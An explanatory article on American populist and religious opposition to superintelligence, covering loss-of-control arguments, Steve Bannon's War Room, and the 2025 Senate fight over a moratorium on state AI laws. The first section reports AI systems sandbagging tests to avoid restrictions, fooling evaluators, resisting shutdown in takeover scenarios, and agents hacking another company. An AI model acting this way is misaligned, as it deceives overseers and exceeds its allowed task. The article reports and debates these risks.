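# Populist, religious and public opposition to superintelligence in the United States, 2025 to 2026

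## The arguments and the groups before 2025

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI) that would significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Several leading AI companies say they aim to build it. Until 2025, the people who wanted to stop or delay it were mostly computer scientists, philosophers and the donors who funded their work. Their main reason was that such a system might permanently escape human control. In 2025 and 2026, part of the American populist right and some religious leaders repeated this warning and added their own reasons, about work, children and God, which do not all support the same law.

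### The loss-of-control argument

Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, three founders of computing, all raised the fear of machines beyond human control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a research review guided by over 100 experts, defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. The most extreme case is existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. The argument that this could happen has several steps, and a person can accept the early ones and still reject the conclusion.

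The argument against building superintelligence begins with how developers make AI models. An ordinary program carries out instructions that a programmer wrote. To build a modern AI model, developers run examples through a neural network, a large set of simple calculating units with adjustable connections between them, and an algorithm adjusts those connections whenever the network makes a mistake. After billions or trillions of examples the network performs well, but nobody wrote the procedure it ends up with, and researchers can read only fragments of it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit that argues for halting work on superintelligence. MIRI's *The Problem* describes AIs as "grown", not designed. It cites Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the method, who compared the engineers' role to designing the principle of evolution. Few specialists dispute this part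 of the argument.

Developers therefore have to infer a model's goals from its behaviour, which can mislead. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent trained to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When the trainers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. "Get the coin" and "go to that spot" had produced identical behaviour in training, so the trainers could not have known from watching it which goal the agent had learned. In another experiment, human feedback made systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were right without improving the answers. Test results can also mislead, because some models now detect when they are being tested, and in some experiments models scored lower than usual when researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions.

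MIRI's researchers use the example of the chess program Stockfish, which has no feelings about its opponent but changes its plan around every obstacle and keeps playing to win. They argue that a system pursuing a real-world goal with the same persistence would treat a shutdown or a change to its goal as another obstacle, because almost any goal is easier to reach if the system stays running and keeps hold of resources. *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat to humanity* (Brumfiel, 2026) retold the standard illustration for radio listeners: an AI told to make paper clips builds a factory, mines more and more iron ore, and finally gets rid of the humans who try to switch it off.

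People would win that contest against a weak system, but MIRI's researchers think people would lose to a superintelligence, which they picture as at least a small nation of brilliant scientists working day and night at ten thousand times human speed. MIRI's leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90 per cent if there is no forceful policy response. People in the field call such a personal estimate a p(doom). The estimates vary widely, and the same person may give different ones. Hinton has offered 10 per cent over twenty years as a reasonable figure to give governments, but has said elsewhere that he really thinks the risk is above 50 per cent. These figures are judgements, and nobody has a way to measure the risk.

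Experts disagree mostly about the later steps. MIRI's researchers think that solving long, difficult problems is essentially the same thing as stubbornly pursuing goals, so any AI capable enough to be called superintelligent would very probably resist correction. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues treat the two as separate. They say that to undermine control, a system needs the capability, a propensity to use it, and a setting that gives it the necessary access. They report that some experts expect AI never to gain the capability, or expect monitoring to catch the danger in time. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has for years called the warnings overblown, as The Standard's *Doomers and boosters* recounts.

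In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that AI agents, meaning systems that act on their own over many steps, could not yet operate for long enough to cause a loss of control. That summer, however, more than a thousand of OpenAI's agents organised themselves during a test and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, according to Brumfiel. The incident supports the claim that capable systems will pursue a task by means their makers never intended, but it does not establish that people could no longer stop them. People could also lose control slowly, without any rebellion by AI systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes the possibility that these systems gradually gain economic, cultural and governmental influence. Populists who distrust large companies may find this easier to believe than the paper clip scenario.

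### Rationalists, effective altruists and the letters of 2023

Much of this reasoning took shape among the rationalists, the community around the internet forum LessWrong. Their best-known figure is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist and co-founder of MIRI who has argued for two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity. Effective altruism (EA) is a separate movement with an overlapping membership. Its adherents use evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. They began with global poverty, and many later concluded that preventing a catastrophe that would affect all future generations mattered more. EA donors have funded much of the research on AI safety. The groups can be hard for outsiders to tell apart, and Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing. Here's our guide to the different factions* (2026) places Yudkowsky in EA.

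University researchers made the argument more credible. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, told a Senate hearing in July 2023 that AI as general as human intelligence could pose risks as severe as human extinction. The physicist Max Tegmark heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that organized petitions about these risks.

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to step in if the laboratories refused. By early May the letter had 27,565 signatures, including those of Bengio, Russell and Elon Musk. The heads of the companies with the most at stake, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, did not sign, according to Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley*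 (2023). Yudkowsky went much further in the same weeks, writing in *TIME* that the danger might require destroying a rogue data centre in an airstrike.

The heads of the laboratories did sign the next text, a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) presented it on 30 May. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, but nobody from Meta's leadership. The sentence named no remedy, which is surely part of why the laboratory heads could sign it. In 2025, the Center for AI Safety said its aim had been to establish a consensus about the risk, whereas the pause letter had demanded a specific policy on a clear timetable.

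### Why conservatives kept their distance

Conservatives had grounds for seeing this community as secular, coastal and left-leaning. It was centred around San Francisco, and ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia*, a guide to the factions from the time of the pause letter, placed it among the "strange but influential subcultures" of an insular industry. Its arguments did not draw on religion. MIRI's researchers argue that evolution has produced only a small share of the possible kinds of mind, so machines can go well beyond human minds. A reader who believes that God made man in his own image would struggle to accept that premise. The community's remedies also sounded left-wing to Americans: new regulatory authorities, public money for research and, in MIRI's case, a worldwide ban that sets national rivalry aside. Outsiders could see all this, but it does not show how members voted or worshipped.

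The signatories of the pause letter suggest that its organisers had few conservative contacts. The prominent signatories the Future of Life Institute highlights are mostly professors, technologists and research institute directors. Andrew Yang, a 2020 presidential candidate, is the only American politician among them, and there are no pastors or Republican officeholders.

The people warning about the technology also mixed with the people building it. Justen points out in *A guide to the AI tribes* that the man most responsible for warning the world about extinction also helped to launch Google DeepMind. Justen discloses that an EA-aligned funder, Coefficient Giving, supports his employer. Coefficient Giving's founder, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to one of its co-founders. In 2023, a jury convicted Sam Bankman-Fried, a prominent EA supporter, of fraud at his cryptocurrency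 exchange, FTX. Opponents of regulation could therefore call the movement a well-financed "cult" or a front for companies that wanted rules to crush their rivals.

### The split in Trump's coalition

Donald Trump returned to office in 2025 with the support of two groups that wanted opposite things from technology. Mint's *MAGA is divided over the promise and perils of AI* calls them "secular techno-libertarians and religious paleo-conservatives". "Secular" here describes technology investors, not AI safety researchers, though churchgoers in a state like Missouri may have seen both as godless people from California.

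The tech right consists of investors, founders and officials who want fast development and little regulation. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became the White House "AI czar" (he has since left the post). Marc Andreessen, another investor, had already set out the group's beliefs. In a widely read 2023 essay, he argued that earlier waves of automation created more jobs than they destroyed and that the existential fears were overblown. Prospect reported that he then attacked "trust and safety" and "tech ethics" in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto". If AI will speed up medicine and raise living standards, every year of delay also harms people, and heavy rules fall hardest on small firms that cannot pay for compliance. The tech right also argues that regulation at home could let China overtake the United States.

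The administration sided with them. Even Republican governors who fought the administration over state powers in 2025 endorsed what they called the president's vision of American AI dominance. The Defense Department was still using similar language in September 2026, when it posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism," according to Texas Public Radio.

Musk does not fit well in either group. He has long put the odds of AI "going bad" at 10 to 20 per cent and signed the pause letter, but he also founded the AI company xAI, spent heavily to elect Trump and briefly joined the administration, according to The New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington*. In 2025 he was considered one of the tech right's leading figures.

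The populist right distrusts large corporations and puts workers, family, nation and faith first. Its leading voices on AI were Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist and host of the *War Room* podcast, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri and Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* traces their quarrel with the tech right partly to issues unrelated to AI. Populists were already angry about the strikes on Iran, the unreleased Epstein files and, most relevant here, the visas that bring foreign engineers to technology companies. AI gave them a new reason to fight people they already resented, and the Senate's 99-to-1 vote in 2025 against a federal ban on state AI laws gave them an early win. Bannon wanted to cut China off from American AI technology altogether, so that nobody could cite Chinese progress as a reason to hurry, as the tech right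 did.

### Four objections and the laws they support

Peyton Hornberger of the Alliance for Secure AI, a non-profit that urges caution, sorts the concerns into two "buckets", immediate harms and existential threats. Two categories are too few for working out what law should follow, because there are at least four separate objections. Speakers often mix them, as does the pause letter, which raises questions in one paragraph about propaganda, lost jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace people, and the loss of control of civilisation.

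The loss-of-control argument leads most directly to a legal ban on developing superintelligence. If MIRI's researchers are right, rules on products would not prevent the danger, because it begins when the system exists, and one reckless country could cause a catastrophe by building it. They want a worldwide ban, but first an "off switch" that would track hardware and monitor sites so that governments could shut down the most advanced projects. The case for a ban weakens as the estimated probability of catastrophe, or p(doom), falls. Someone who thinks catastrophe is possible but unlikely may settle for testing and reporting, the approach California's lawmakers have taken. Their Senate Bill 53, according to *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), includes loss of control among the critical safety incidents that developers of the most advanced models should identify and report.

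Objections about jobs and corporate power usually lead to calls for economic regulation. The evidence on jobs is mixed so far. Bengio and colleagues cite research from the United States and Denmark that found no link between an occupation's exposure to AI and overall employment, but also studies that found falling employment among early-career workers in the most exposed occupations. The case for prohibition needs the further premise that superintelligence would do nearly all work more cheaply than people and leave no labour market to regulate. Allies who share these objections can disagree about that premise. At a Washington conference in September 2026, Bannon asked for slower development and a national regulator, while Bernie Sanders, the socialist senator from Vermont, wanted an immediate pause and a permanent ban on superintelligence.

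Harm to children is an argument for rules on AI products but not, by itself, for anything stronger. Matthew and Maria Raine are suing OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son Adam, who took his own life in April 2025. They allege that its chatbot encouraged him. A chatbot need not be especially intelligent to do such harm, and a superintelligence would not do it in this way if children never talked to it. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, told Woolf it was important that "we don't beta-test on our kids", and also that she wanted Texas to remain a state of light regulation. The two positions are compatible, and a legislature could meet every such demand for child protection without affecting the race to superintelligence.

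The religious objection can be stricter than MIRI's because it can apply even to a system that engineers have proved safe. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, summarises the evangelical view as the belief that God gave humans a special place and that "we are not to be superseded by anything else". Joe Allen, a contributor to *War Room*, has written a book against transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to surpass their biological limits. He told Woolf that building something greater than the human mind was "among the most blasphemous endeavors that one could embark upon". The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, by contrast, calls for a prohibition that could end once scientists broadly agree on safety. Religious opponents and people concerned mainly about safety can both sign it, though they may disagree about whether a safe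 superintelligence should be built.

Many believers, however, object to particular uses of AI but not to AI itself. A group of Christian ministers who wrote to the White House in May 2025 wanted "the AI revolution accelerating responsibly". One of them, Jeff Grenell, trains pastors and advises them to let AI write the outline of a sermon but never the manuscript.

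## Steve Bannon's War Room and its case against AI

Joe Allen reached a mass audience with his religious case on *War Room*, the political programme that Steve Bannon has hosted since October 2019. Bannon was a naval officer, an investment banker and the executive chairman of Breitbart News before he became Trump's chief strategist in 2017. Becker calls the programme "highly influential within the American populist movement" in *Steve Bannon*, an interview from October 2025. Bannon broadcasts from a basement studio near the Capitol for four hours every weekday and two on Saturdays, and the network Real America's Voice carries the video.

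Listeners first came to the programme for subjects other than AI. WBUR's *Far-right radio and the fight for American democracy* (2022) quotes the message of one 6 January episode: "Trump won. And Biden's illegitimate." In November 2020, YouTube, Spotify, Twitter and Facebook removed the show after Bannon called for beheading Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious-disease expert, and Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, according to Cliffipedia's *War Room (podcast)*. Bannon was therefore quarrelling with technology companies long before he campaigned about AI. His audience also had little reason to trust the sort of eminent scientist who signed the letters of 2023, so anyone who wanted to alarm them about AI needed other authorities.

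There appears to be no reliable public count of *War Room*'s listeners, though Cliffipedia reports that the website Podcharts regularly ranks it among the top ten political podcasts in the United States. Bannon's influence on politicians is easier to see, for instance in the Senate fight over state AI laws.

### Allen's argument from blasphemy

Allen toured the world as an arena rigger for concerts and cage fights, and for his master's degree at Boston University he studied religion in light of human evolution and cognitive science, according to Lit Hub's *Joe Allen on Transhumanism and the War Against Humanity*. He became *War Room*'s "transhumanism editor". By 2026 he was also leading an advocacy group for AI regulation with the activist Amy Kremer, according to StationLM's *Episode 5289*, a podcast summary.

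*Dark Aeon* (Allen and Bannon, 2023), which Allen wrote and Bannon introduced, defines transhumanism as "the great merger of humankind with the Machine". Allen writes that the merger now consists of billions of people using smartphones, and that people will later wire their brains to AI systems. This definition is much broader than the usual one, and it lets Allen start with a device his audience already has rather than a hypothetical machine. But if using a smartphone counts as transhumanism, nearly everyone who watches *War Room* is taking part, and it is hard to say what a legislature should forbid.

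Allen's argument about superintelligence is narrower. He told Woolf that developers intend first to create an image of the human mind, and then something greater, which would be "a de facto God". His wording recalls the biblical commandments against idols and against other gods, though he calls himself a "heterodox Christian" and says he is not a fundamentalist. By this argument, trying to build such a machine is a sin even if the engineers fail or succeed in making it safe.

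Allen added that "even a true dogged atheist should be disturbed by this". He did not say why, but the words "de facto" suggest a reason. Someone who does not believe in God can still object to living under a machine with a god's power, because people could neither check its reasoning nor overrule it. This argument is close to that of the researchers at MIRI and open to the same criticism, since it gives an atheist cause to worry only if such a machine is possible and people would fail to control it. A believer who accepts the first version of the argument does not need to settle either question.

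### Demons, feudal lords and horsemen

Bannon used more vivid language than Allen, and he dropped some parts of the researchers' argument and added others. He says "We are summoning the demon" where the researchers talk about p(doom). The phrase comes from Silicon Valley. A June 2025 Salon article traces it to a 2014 interview in which Elon Musk said that "with artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon", and says that Musk's critics on the right also object to a profile picture of him in armour bearing an occult symbol.

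A sceptic can ask where a p(doom) of 10 per cent came from, or weigh it against the diseases that AI might cure. People don't argue that way about a demon. Bannon also dropped the uncertainty, telling his audience that the most radical transformation in human history was coming "as sure as the turning of the Earth". The demon image leaves out the technical mechanism, in which a network learns the wrong goal in training, and adds a summoner to blame, which the technical argument doesn't require.

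Even Allen, Bannon's own editor, is unsure how literally Bannon means all this. He told Salon he doubted that Bannon meant the apocalyptic language literally. But Bannon has also called transhumanism a blasphemy of the Holy Spirit, the sin that the Gospels say God will not forgive, and Allen thinks Bannon means that "in a much more literal sense than I would take it myself".

Bannon turned the researchers' worry about concentrated power into a charge of "techno-feudalism". In an interview recounted in New Lines Magazine's *Steve Bannon and Elon Musk Are Battling for the Soul of Trumpism*, he said Musk's ideology "is taking us back a millennium to feudalism". Medieval lords held the land that everyone else needed to live, and a few companies might come to hold the machines. The comparison fits poorly with the image of AI as a summoned demon, which its summoner cannot control. AI companies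 that became a new aristocracy would have kept control of their systems, which MIRI's researchers say they could not do with a superintelligence. Someone could believe in both dangers by expecting the owners to rule until they lose control, but Bannon tends to use whichever image suits the moment.

Bannon called the company chiefs the "four horsemen of the apocalypse", after the riders in the Book of Revelation who bring conquest, war, famine and death, and named Dario Amodei, Musk and Sam Altman. Amodei and Altman had signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and AI-safety advocates could cite their signatures as evidence that even the builders saw the danger. Bannon treats the builders' predictions more like a confession. He told his audience that these men were "the most irresponsible people", pursuing eternal life, money and power because they did not believe in the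 principles of the "Judeo-Christian West".

The strength of the argument about loss of control does not depend on the motives of the people running the laboratories. Allen seems to see this better than Bannon does. The description of *Dark Aeon* on the library service Hoopla quotes his phrase "good people constructing a digital abomination". Blaming individuals is more useful on the radio, but a listener who is told that the problem is Altman or Musk may conclude that better people could build superintelligence safely.

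The translation also made the remedy less clear. In the broadcast that Mint quotes, Bannon wanted AI "stopped, slowed down and put in the control of humans". His listeners could agree with all of this and still want very different laws, because stopping AI would require a ban, slowing it might require only a licensing system, and human control assumes that someone keeps building it.

### Nate Soares and Geoffrey Miller on the programme

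*War Room* also let AI-safety advocates speak for themselves. Allen had interviewed Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, by early September 2025, according to *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week*, a post by the psychology professor Geoffrey Miller (geoffreymiller, 2025). No transcript appears to be public, so it is hard to say how Soares adapted his case for this audience or how Allen received it.

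Soares's case is well documented because he gave other interviews while promoting *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. In the Future of Life Institute's *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction (with Nate Soares)* (2025), he starts from MIRI's point that AI systems are grown. He compares aligning an AI, which means giving it the goals its makers intend, to computer security, where a single overlooked flaw can let an attacker in. He concludes that nobody can currently align a superintelligence. Engineers in other fields learn from their failures, but Soares says there would be no second try with superintelligence, so he wants an international ban on research towards it. He also made the case to another conservative outlet, in The American Conservative's *Nate Soares Warns of Superintelligent AI*.

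Soares's argument doesn't depend on a belief in God or demons, or even on a dislike of billionaires. At least one of his ideas has also appeared on *War Room*, though it may not have come from him. StationLM's *Episode 5284* transcribes a 2026 broadcast in which Bannon said of an Anthropic system that was good at hacking, "It taught itself how to do this." That exaggerates, since developers trained the system, but it is a fair popular version of the claim that nobody writes a modern AI's procedures by hand.

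Allen briefly interviewed Miller around the time of Miller's speech to a conference of national conservatives. Later that month Miller returned to the programme for 48 minutes to try out new arguments and metaphors on Trump's supporters. He spoke of having "a prayer" for the AI developers. A reader on an effective altruist forum warned him that many viewers would take the word literally and think him insincere when they learned he practised no religion. Miller, who describes himself as agnostic, replied that praying was fine even for an atheist who faced extinction. Using religious language as an agnostic put his credibility at more risk than Allen had taken by inviting atheists to share a believer's alarm.

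### Silicon Valley's power or superintelligence

In December 2025 Bannon attacked the commentator Ben Shapiro in a speech at AmericaFest, the conference of the conservative youth organisation Turning Point USA. The attack could be read as part of the right's quarrel over Israel. A few days later, in an interview for Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion*, Bannon dismissed that quarrel as "noise" and said AI was "the central issue of our time". He expected it to dominate the 2026 midterm elections. Bannon, who has 22 hours of airtime a week, also complained that "you can't get anybody to talk about it".

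Bannon then explained the issue by asking, "Who controls the country? Who decides what direction we go?" and whether the "tech bros" or the American people were going to "run the deal". One could ask the same questions about a railway monopoly or a large bank, so they support the reading that Bannon opposes Silicon Valley's power more than he fears superintelligence.

*Steve Bannon says MAGA populism will win* (Inskeep, 2025) reported in January 2025, before the fight over state AI laws, that Bannon was confident populism would beat the billionaires around Trump. New Lines Magazine quotes him dismissing the leading technology investors as "completely atheistic, 11-year-old boys" and vowing to resist handing the nation over to them. He has called on Trump to nationalise SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, and Salon suggests that AI may be another part of his struggle with Musk for influence. *Daily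 Signal Reporter Discusses White House's AI Divide With Steve Bannon* (Perrotta, 2026) describes a January 2026 *War Room* segment in which a guest counted four coalitions competing for Trump's attention on AI, three of them united against the investors who want faster development.

Bannon is also willing to use weak arguments if they hurt the companies. The Blaze Media article says Bannon will tell any reporter who listens that data centres are draining the country's aquifers. It estimates that all American data centres account for about 0.2 per cent of national freshwater consumption, though the effect on a particular district can matter more. It says both left and right raise such complaints mainly to weaken the billionaires. The writer has an interest in the debate because he builds AI tools for a living and wants the technology spread widely, but his water estimate does not depend on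 that interest.

Judging by the dates, the campaign is probably more than a grudge. Allen was making predictions about AI on the show in 2020, according to StationLM's *Bannon's War Room*, and *Dark Aeon* came out in 2023, before Musk spent heavily to return Trump to office. In the 2026 broadcast about Anthropic, Allen expressed a fear of what AI can do, whoever owns it, when he described "a non-human mind that excels at hacking". Bannon also has a fear that goes beyond ownership, but it is mostly about what people will do to themselves. He accuses Musk of wanting to replace "Homo sapiens 1.0" with "Homo sapiens 2.0", humans fused with their technology.

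Bannon probably distrusts the owners of AI more than he fears superintelligence itself, whereas Allen's main fear is the technology. If the federal government took over the AI laboratories and built a superintelligence under elected leaders, the American people would be in charge, at least formally, and much of Bannon's complaint to Blaze Media would lose its force. Soares and Allen would object exactly as before. Bannon's demand for the nationalisation of SpaceX suggests that he might accept such an arrangement, but his later signature on a statement calling for a superintelligence prohibition suggests that he would not.

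Either way, their listeners also hear from Trump. Allen told Woolf that people look to politicians for "social proof", and that they take the president's friendliness towards the "tech oligarchs" as a sign that these are the good guys. He hopes that warnings from Republicans such as Marsha Blackburn and Marjorie Taylor Greene will make people suspicious of the oligarchs. A commenter on the LessWrong post *MAGA speakers at NatCon were mostly against AI* argues that loyalty to Trump holds the movement together, so opponents of AI would lose many of these allies if he said that AI was good.

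### Acemoglu's objection

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks that warnings like Bannon's may help AI companies. He told Salon that many of the industry's own warnings are in effect marketing, because talk of superintelligence helps the companies raise money, hold public attention and win people over. Roger McNamee, a venture capitalist turned critic of the industry, made a similar point to Woolf about p(doom), saying that companies that need trillions of dollars have to make their product look revolutionary.

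The objection is awkward for *War Room* because Bannon's evidence comes from the heads of AI companies. He told listeners that the "Big Bang" of AI had arrived, citing Amodei, Musk and Altman. He thinks these men are irresponsible and greedy, yet he accepts the forecast they use to sell their products and repeats it to people who might otherwise have ignored it. If the objection is right, he would do better to talk about what existing products do to workers and children.

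Allen has not answered Acemoglu directly, but he told Salon that Alex Jones, the founder of the conspiracy site InfoWars, and others on the fringe take the idea of runaway AI "entirely too seriously". The objection also leaves intact his argument from blasphemy, which is about what the builders intend. If they promise to build a god, they have declared that intention whether or not they can do it. People with nothing to sell also give the warnings. If governments adopted the ban Soares wants, the investment that Acemoglu says such talk attracts would lose its purpose. According to Woolf, Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and others pledged $200 million in August 2025 to political funds that would target AI-sceptical politicians. It would be odd for companies to do this to people whose warnings advertise their products, though a company may well welcome the publicity and still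 fear regulation.

Acemoglu's claim is about who gains from the warnings, and a warning can be both profitable and true. He seems to accept this himself. He used to think human-level AI might be possible within 60 years, and recent progress has persuaded him that it could come sooner, although he maintains that today's systems calculate in a way fundamentally unlike human thought. McNamee goes further and sees no route to existential risk from "a thing that applies statistical processes to stored data", except through mass unemployment followed by revolution. That description also fits the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, so it is not enough to determine what such a system can do.

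## The fight over a ban on state AI laws

The populist right first took on the AI companies in Congress, over whether states could regulate AI. In May 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into the One Big Beautiful Bill, the package of tax cuts and spending that was Trump's main legislative project that year. Seven weeks later, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The margin is weak evidence of a national revolt against the industry, because most of the 99 senators had little reason left to vote to keep it. Hardly anyone on either side was arguing about superintelligence.

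### How the moratorium would have worked

The clause was in a section about replacing the Commerce Department's old computer systems. Under the draft from the House Energy and Commerce Committee (2025), no state "may enforce any law or regulation regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years. Existing laws would have remained in place, but states could not have enforced them. Automated decision systems included any computational process, even ordinary statistical modelling, that produces a score or recommendation and materially influences a human decision, so the clause covered software that ranks job applicants as well as chatbots.

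States could still have enforced laws that made AI easier to deploy, and general laws that treated AI like other systems that do the same job. A state could therefore have sued a chatbot company under an ordinary fraud statute, but could not have required it to publish a safety plan, because that duty would fall only on AI developers.

The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214 (Sullivan 2025, *A Federal AI Power Move... without a Real Preemption Clause*). Marjorie Taylor Greene voted for it and later said she had not known about the moratorium. "I would have voted NO if I had known this was in there," she wrote, in a post that Woolf quotes. Had she voted no, the bill would have failed. The clause was easy to miss. In a Senate speech of 3 June, Jeff Merkley (2025, *AI Civil Rights Act*) complained that it lay "buried nearly 300 pages into this bill". But the committee had published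 its draft more than a week before the vote, and Fortune (2025) had covered the clause on 16 May.

Senate Republicans were using reconciliation, a budget procedure that lets a simple majority pass a bill. The Senate's Byrd rule excludes provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental, so a plain ban on state laws was unlikely to survive, as the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, explained. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee, made the ban a condition of federal funding. His first version, of 5 June, would have withheld federal broadband subsidies from states that regulated AI, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025). On 25 June he renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause" and added $500 million in new funding.

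People then disagreed about how much money was at stake. According to an analysis on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, the new wording would freeze the entire $42.45 billion broadband programme until states complied, including $317 million for Utah, which already had AI laws. The committee's own press release, quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn’t Target BEAD Funding*, said that only states that volunteered for a share of the new $500 million would have to stop enforcing their AI laws.

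The last version, which Cruz and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee agreed on a few days later, partly supports both readings. A state that took none of the new money had no obligations under it. But if a state accepted any of the money and then enforced an AI law, federal officials could take back "grant funds awarded" to it, and the wording does not appear to limit this to the new grants. A state that accepted a few million dollars for AI could therefore have put its much larger broadband grant at risk.

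### The compromise and the 99 to 1 vote

The text of the deal, Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Support for Artificial Intelligence Under the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program*, shortened the moratorium from ten years to five. It also let states keep enforcing some kinds of general law, including laws on child online safety, child sexual abuse material and the use of a person's name, image or voice. The last mattered to Tennessee's musicians. However, these laws had to apply "without undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. A company that a state sued over its chatbot could have argued that the burden was undue, and the moratorium might have expired before the courts settled what the phrase meant. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, called the deal "just another giveaway to tech companies" in the committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell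 Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect*.

Bannon and others complained to Blackburn's office, and she backed out of the agreement. Cruz was bitter on the Senate floor. According to the Congressional Record (2025), he said that Trump had called the agreement "terrific" the night before, and that in the Senate "your word is your currency". He blamed outside interests, listing Communist China, Governor Gavin Newsom of California, the teachers' union leader Randi Weingarten, "transgender groups" and others on the left. He left out Bannon, the Republican governors and the Republican senators who had rebelled.

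Cruz withdrew the compromise, and the Senate voted shortly after 4 a.m. on 1 July. The Daily Caller News Foundation reported that Thom Tillis of North Carolina was the only senator who voted to keep the moratorium, which means Cruz voted to remove his own clause.

By then, voting for the moratorium could no longer save it. Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats, so four defections were enough to defeat it if the Democrats stayed united. Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson had already rebelled, and Blackburn was the fourth. Senators who liked the moratorium could vote against it to avoid a quarrel with their governors and keep the larger bill moving. Cruz said many of his colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter" and suggested a voice vote, which records neither names nor a tally. Blackburn asked for a roll call instead, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 against the moratorium.

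Removing the clause also helped Trump by making the bill easier to pass. Greene had told reporters she would not vote for the bill with the moratorium, according to The Daily Signal, and some conservative senators had similar doubts. "Let's pass this bill," Blackburn said as she asked for votes. The Senate passed it 51 to 50, with Vice President J.D. Vance breaking the tie, and the House followed 218 to 214. Trump signed it on 4 July, according to Inside Privacy. The rebels had defeated the technology companies on the moratorium without blocking the rest of the bill, which Trump cared about more.

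Even Blackburn did not object to overriding state laws in principle. In *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2025), she said on 1 July that Congress could not block the states "until" it had passed its own laws on child safety and privacy, and she wanted those laws to override the states'. In March 2026 she published a draft of such a law. In *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), her office criticized a "patchwork of state laws that has hindered AI innovation", the same complaint the moratorium's supporters had made. The senators who voted together in July 2025 had agreed to remove the moratorium from that bill, but not on who should regulate AI or how strictly.

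### What the opponents said

States' rights was the most common objection to the ban and committed people to the least, since even someone who welcomes AI could raise it. Greene said she would oppose any bill that "destroys federalism". On 27 June, Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas and 16 other Republican governors wrote to the leaders of both chambers, calling the clause "the antithesis of what our Founders envisioned" and asking Congress to let the states go on serving as "laboratories of democracy". They welcomed AI, writing that their states had protected consumers while "encouraging this ever-developing and critical sector". They also accepted that the country was competing with China over AI, but would not "sacrifice the health, safety, and prosperity of its people in this fight".

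Texas state senator Angela Paxton argued for both states' rights and child protection. On 30 June she asked Texas's US senators, Cruz and John Cornyn, to remove the clause, saying it would undo her legislature's work on "preventing child pornography, protecting data privacy, preventing discrimination". Texas had just passed its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which forbids using AI to encourage self-harm or build a social credit system, and the legislature would not meet again for two years. The Dallas Express (2025) points out that her husband, Attorney General Ken Paxton, was then trying to take Cornyn's seat, so her letter was awkward for a family rival. But she kept up the campaign after the vote, which suggests that the letter was not only a manoeuvre against Cornyn.

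State prosecutors were also mainly concerned about children. *A 10-Year AI Moratorium Will Leave Americans ‘Manipulated in Ways We Don’t* (2025), an article in the Christian conservative outlet The Washington Stand, reported that attorneys general from almost every region and political camp feared they could no longer protect children from AI-generated pornography and from chatbots linked to suicides. It counted about 75 laws at risk in 26 states. Some of these warnings went too far. The House version exempted criminal provisions, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, which opposed the moratorium, so states could probably still have prosecuted people who made such images. The objection is stronger for chatbots, because the moratorium would have suspended rules on how companies design their products, such as a rule that chatbots must not encourage children to harm themselves.

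Copyright and likeness mattered most in states with many artists. The governors cited Arkansas's copyright guidelines for generative AI. Blackburn told the Senate that states were protecting broadcasters, podcasters and authors when Congress had failed to, and described the people she was defending as "kids, creators, and conservatives".

Opponents of the ban said less about jobs than one might expect from a populist revolt. Sean O'Brien, president of the Teamsters union, made the clearest statement on the subject, calling the clause "a disaster for communities and working people". The governors mentioned jobs in part of one sentence. Others objected to the companies' power, as Bannon does. Jonathan Skrmetti, Tennessee's attorney general, wanted states to act as a check on "what may well be the most powerful corporations in human history".

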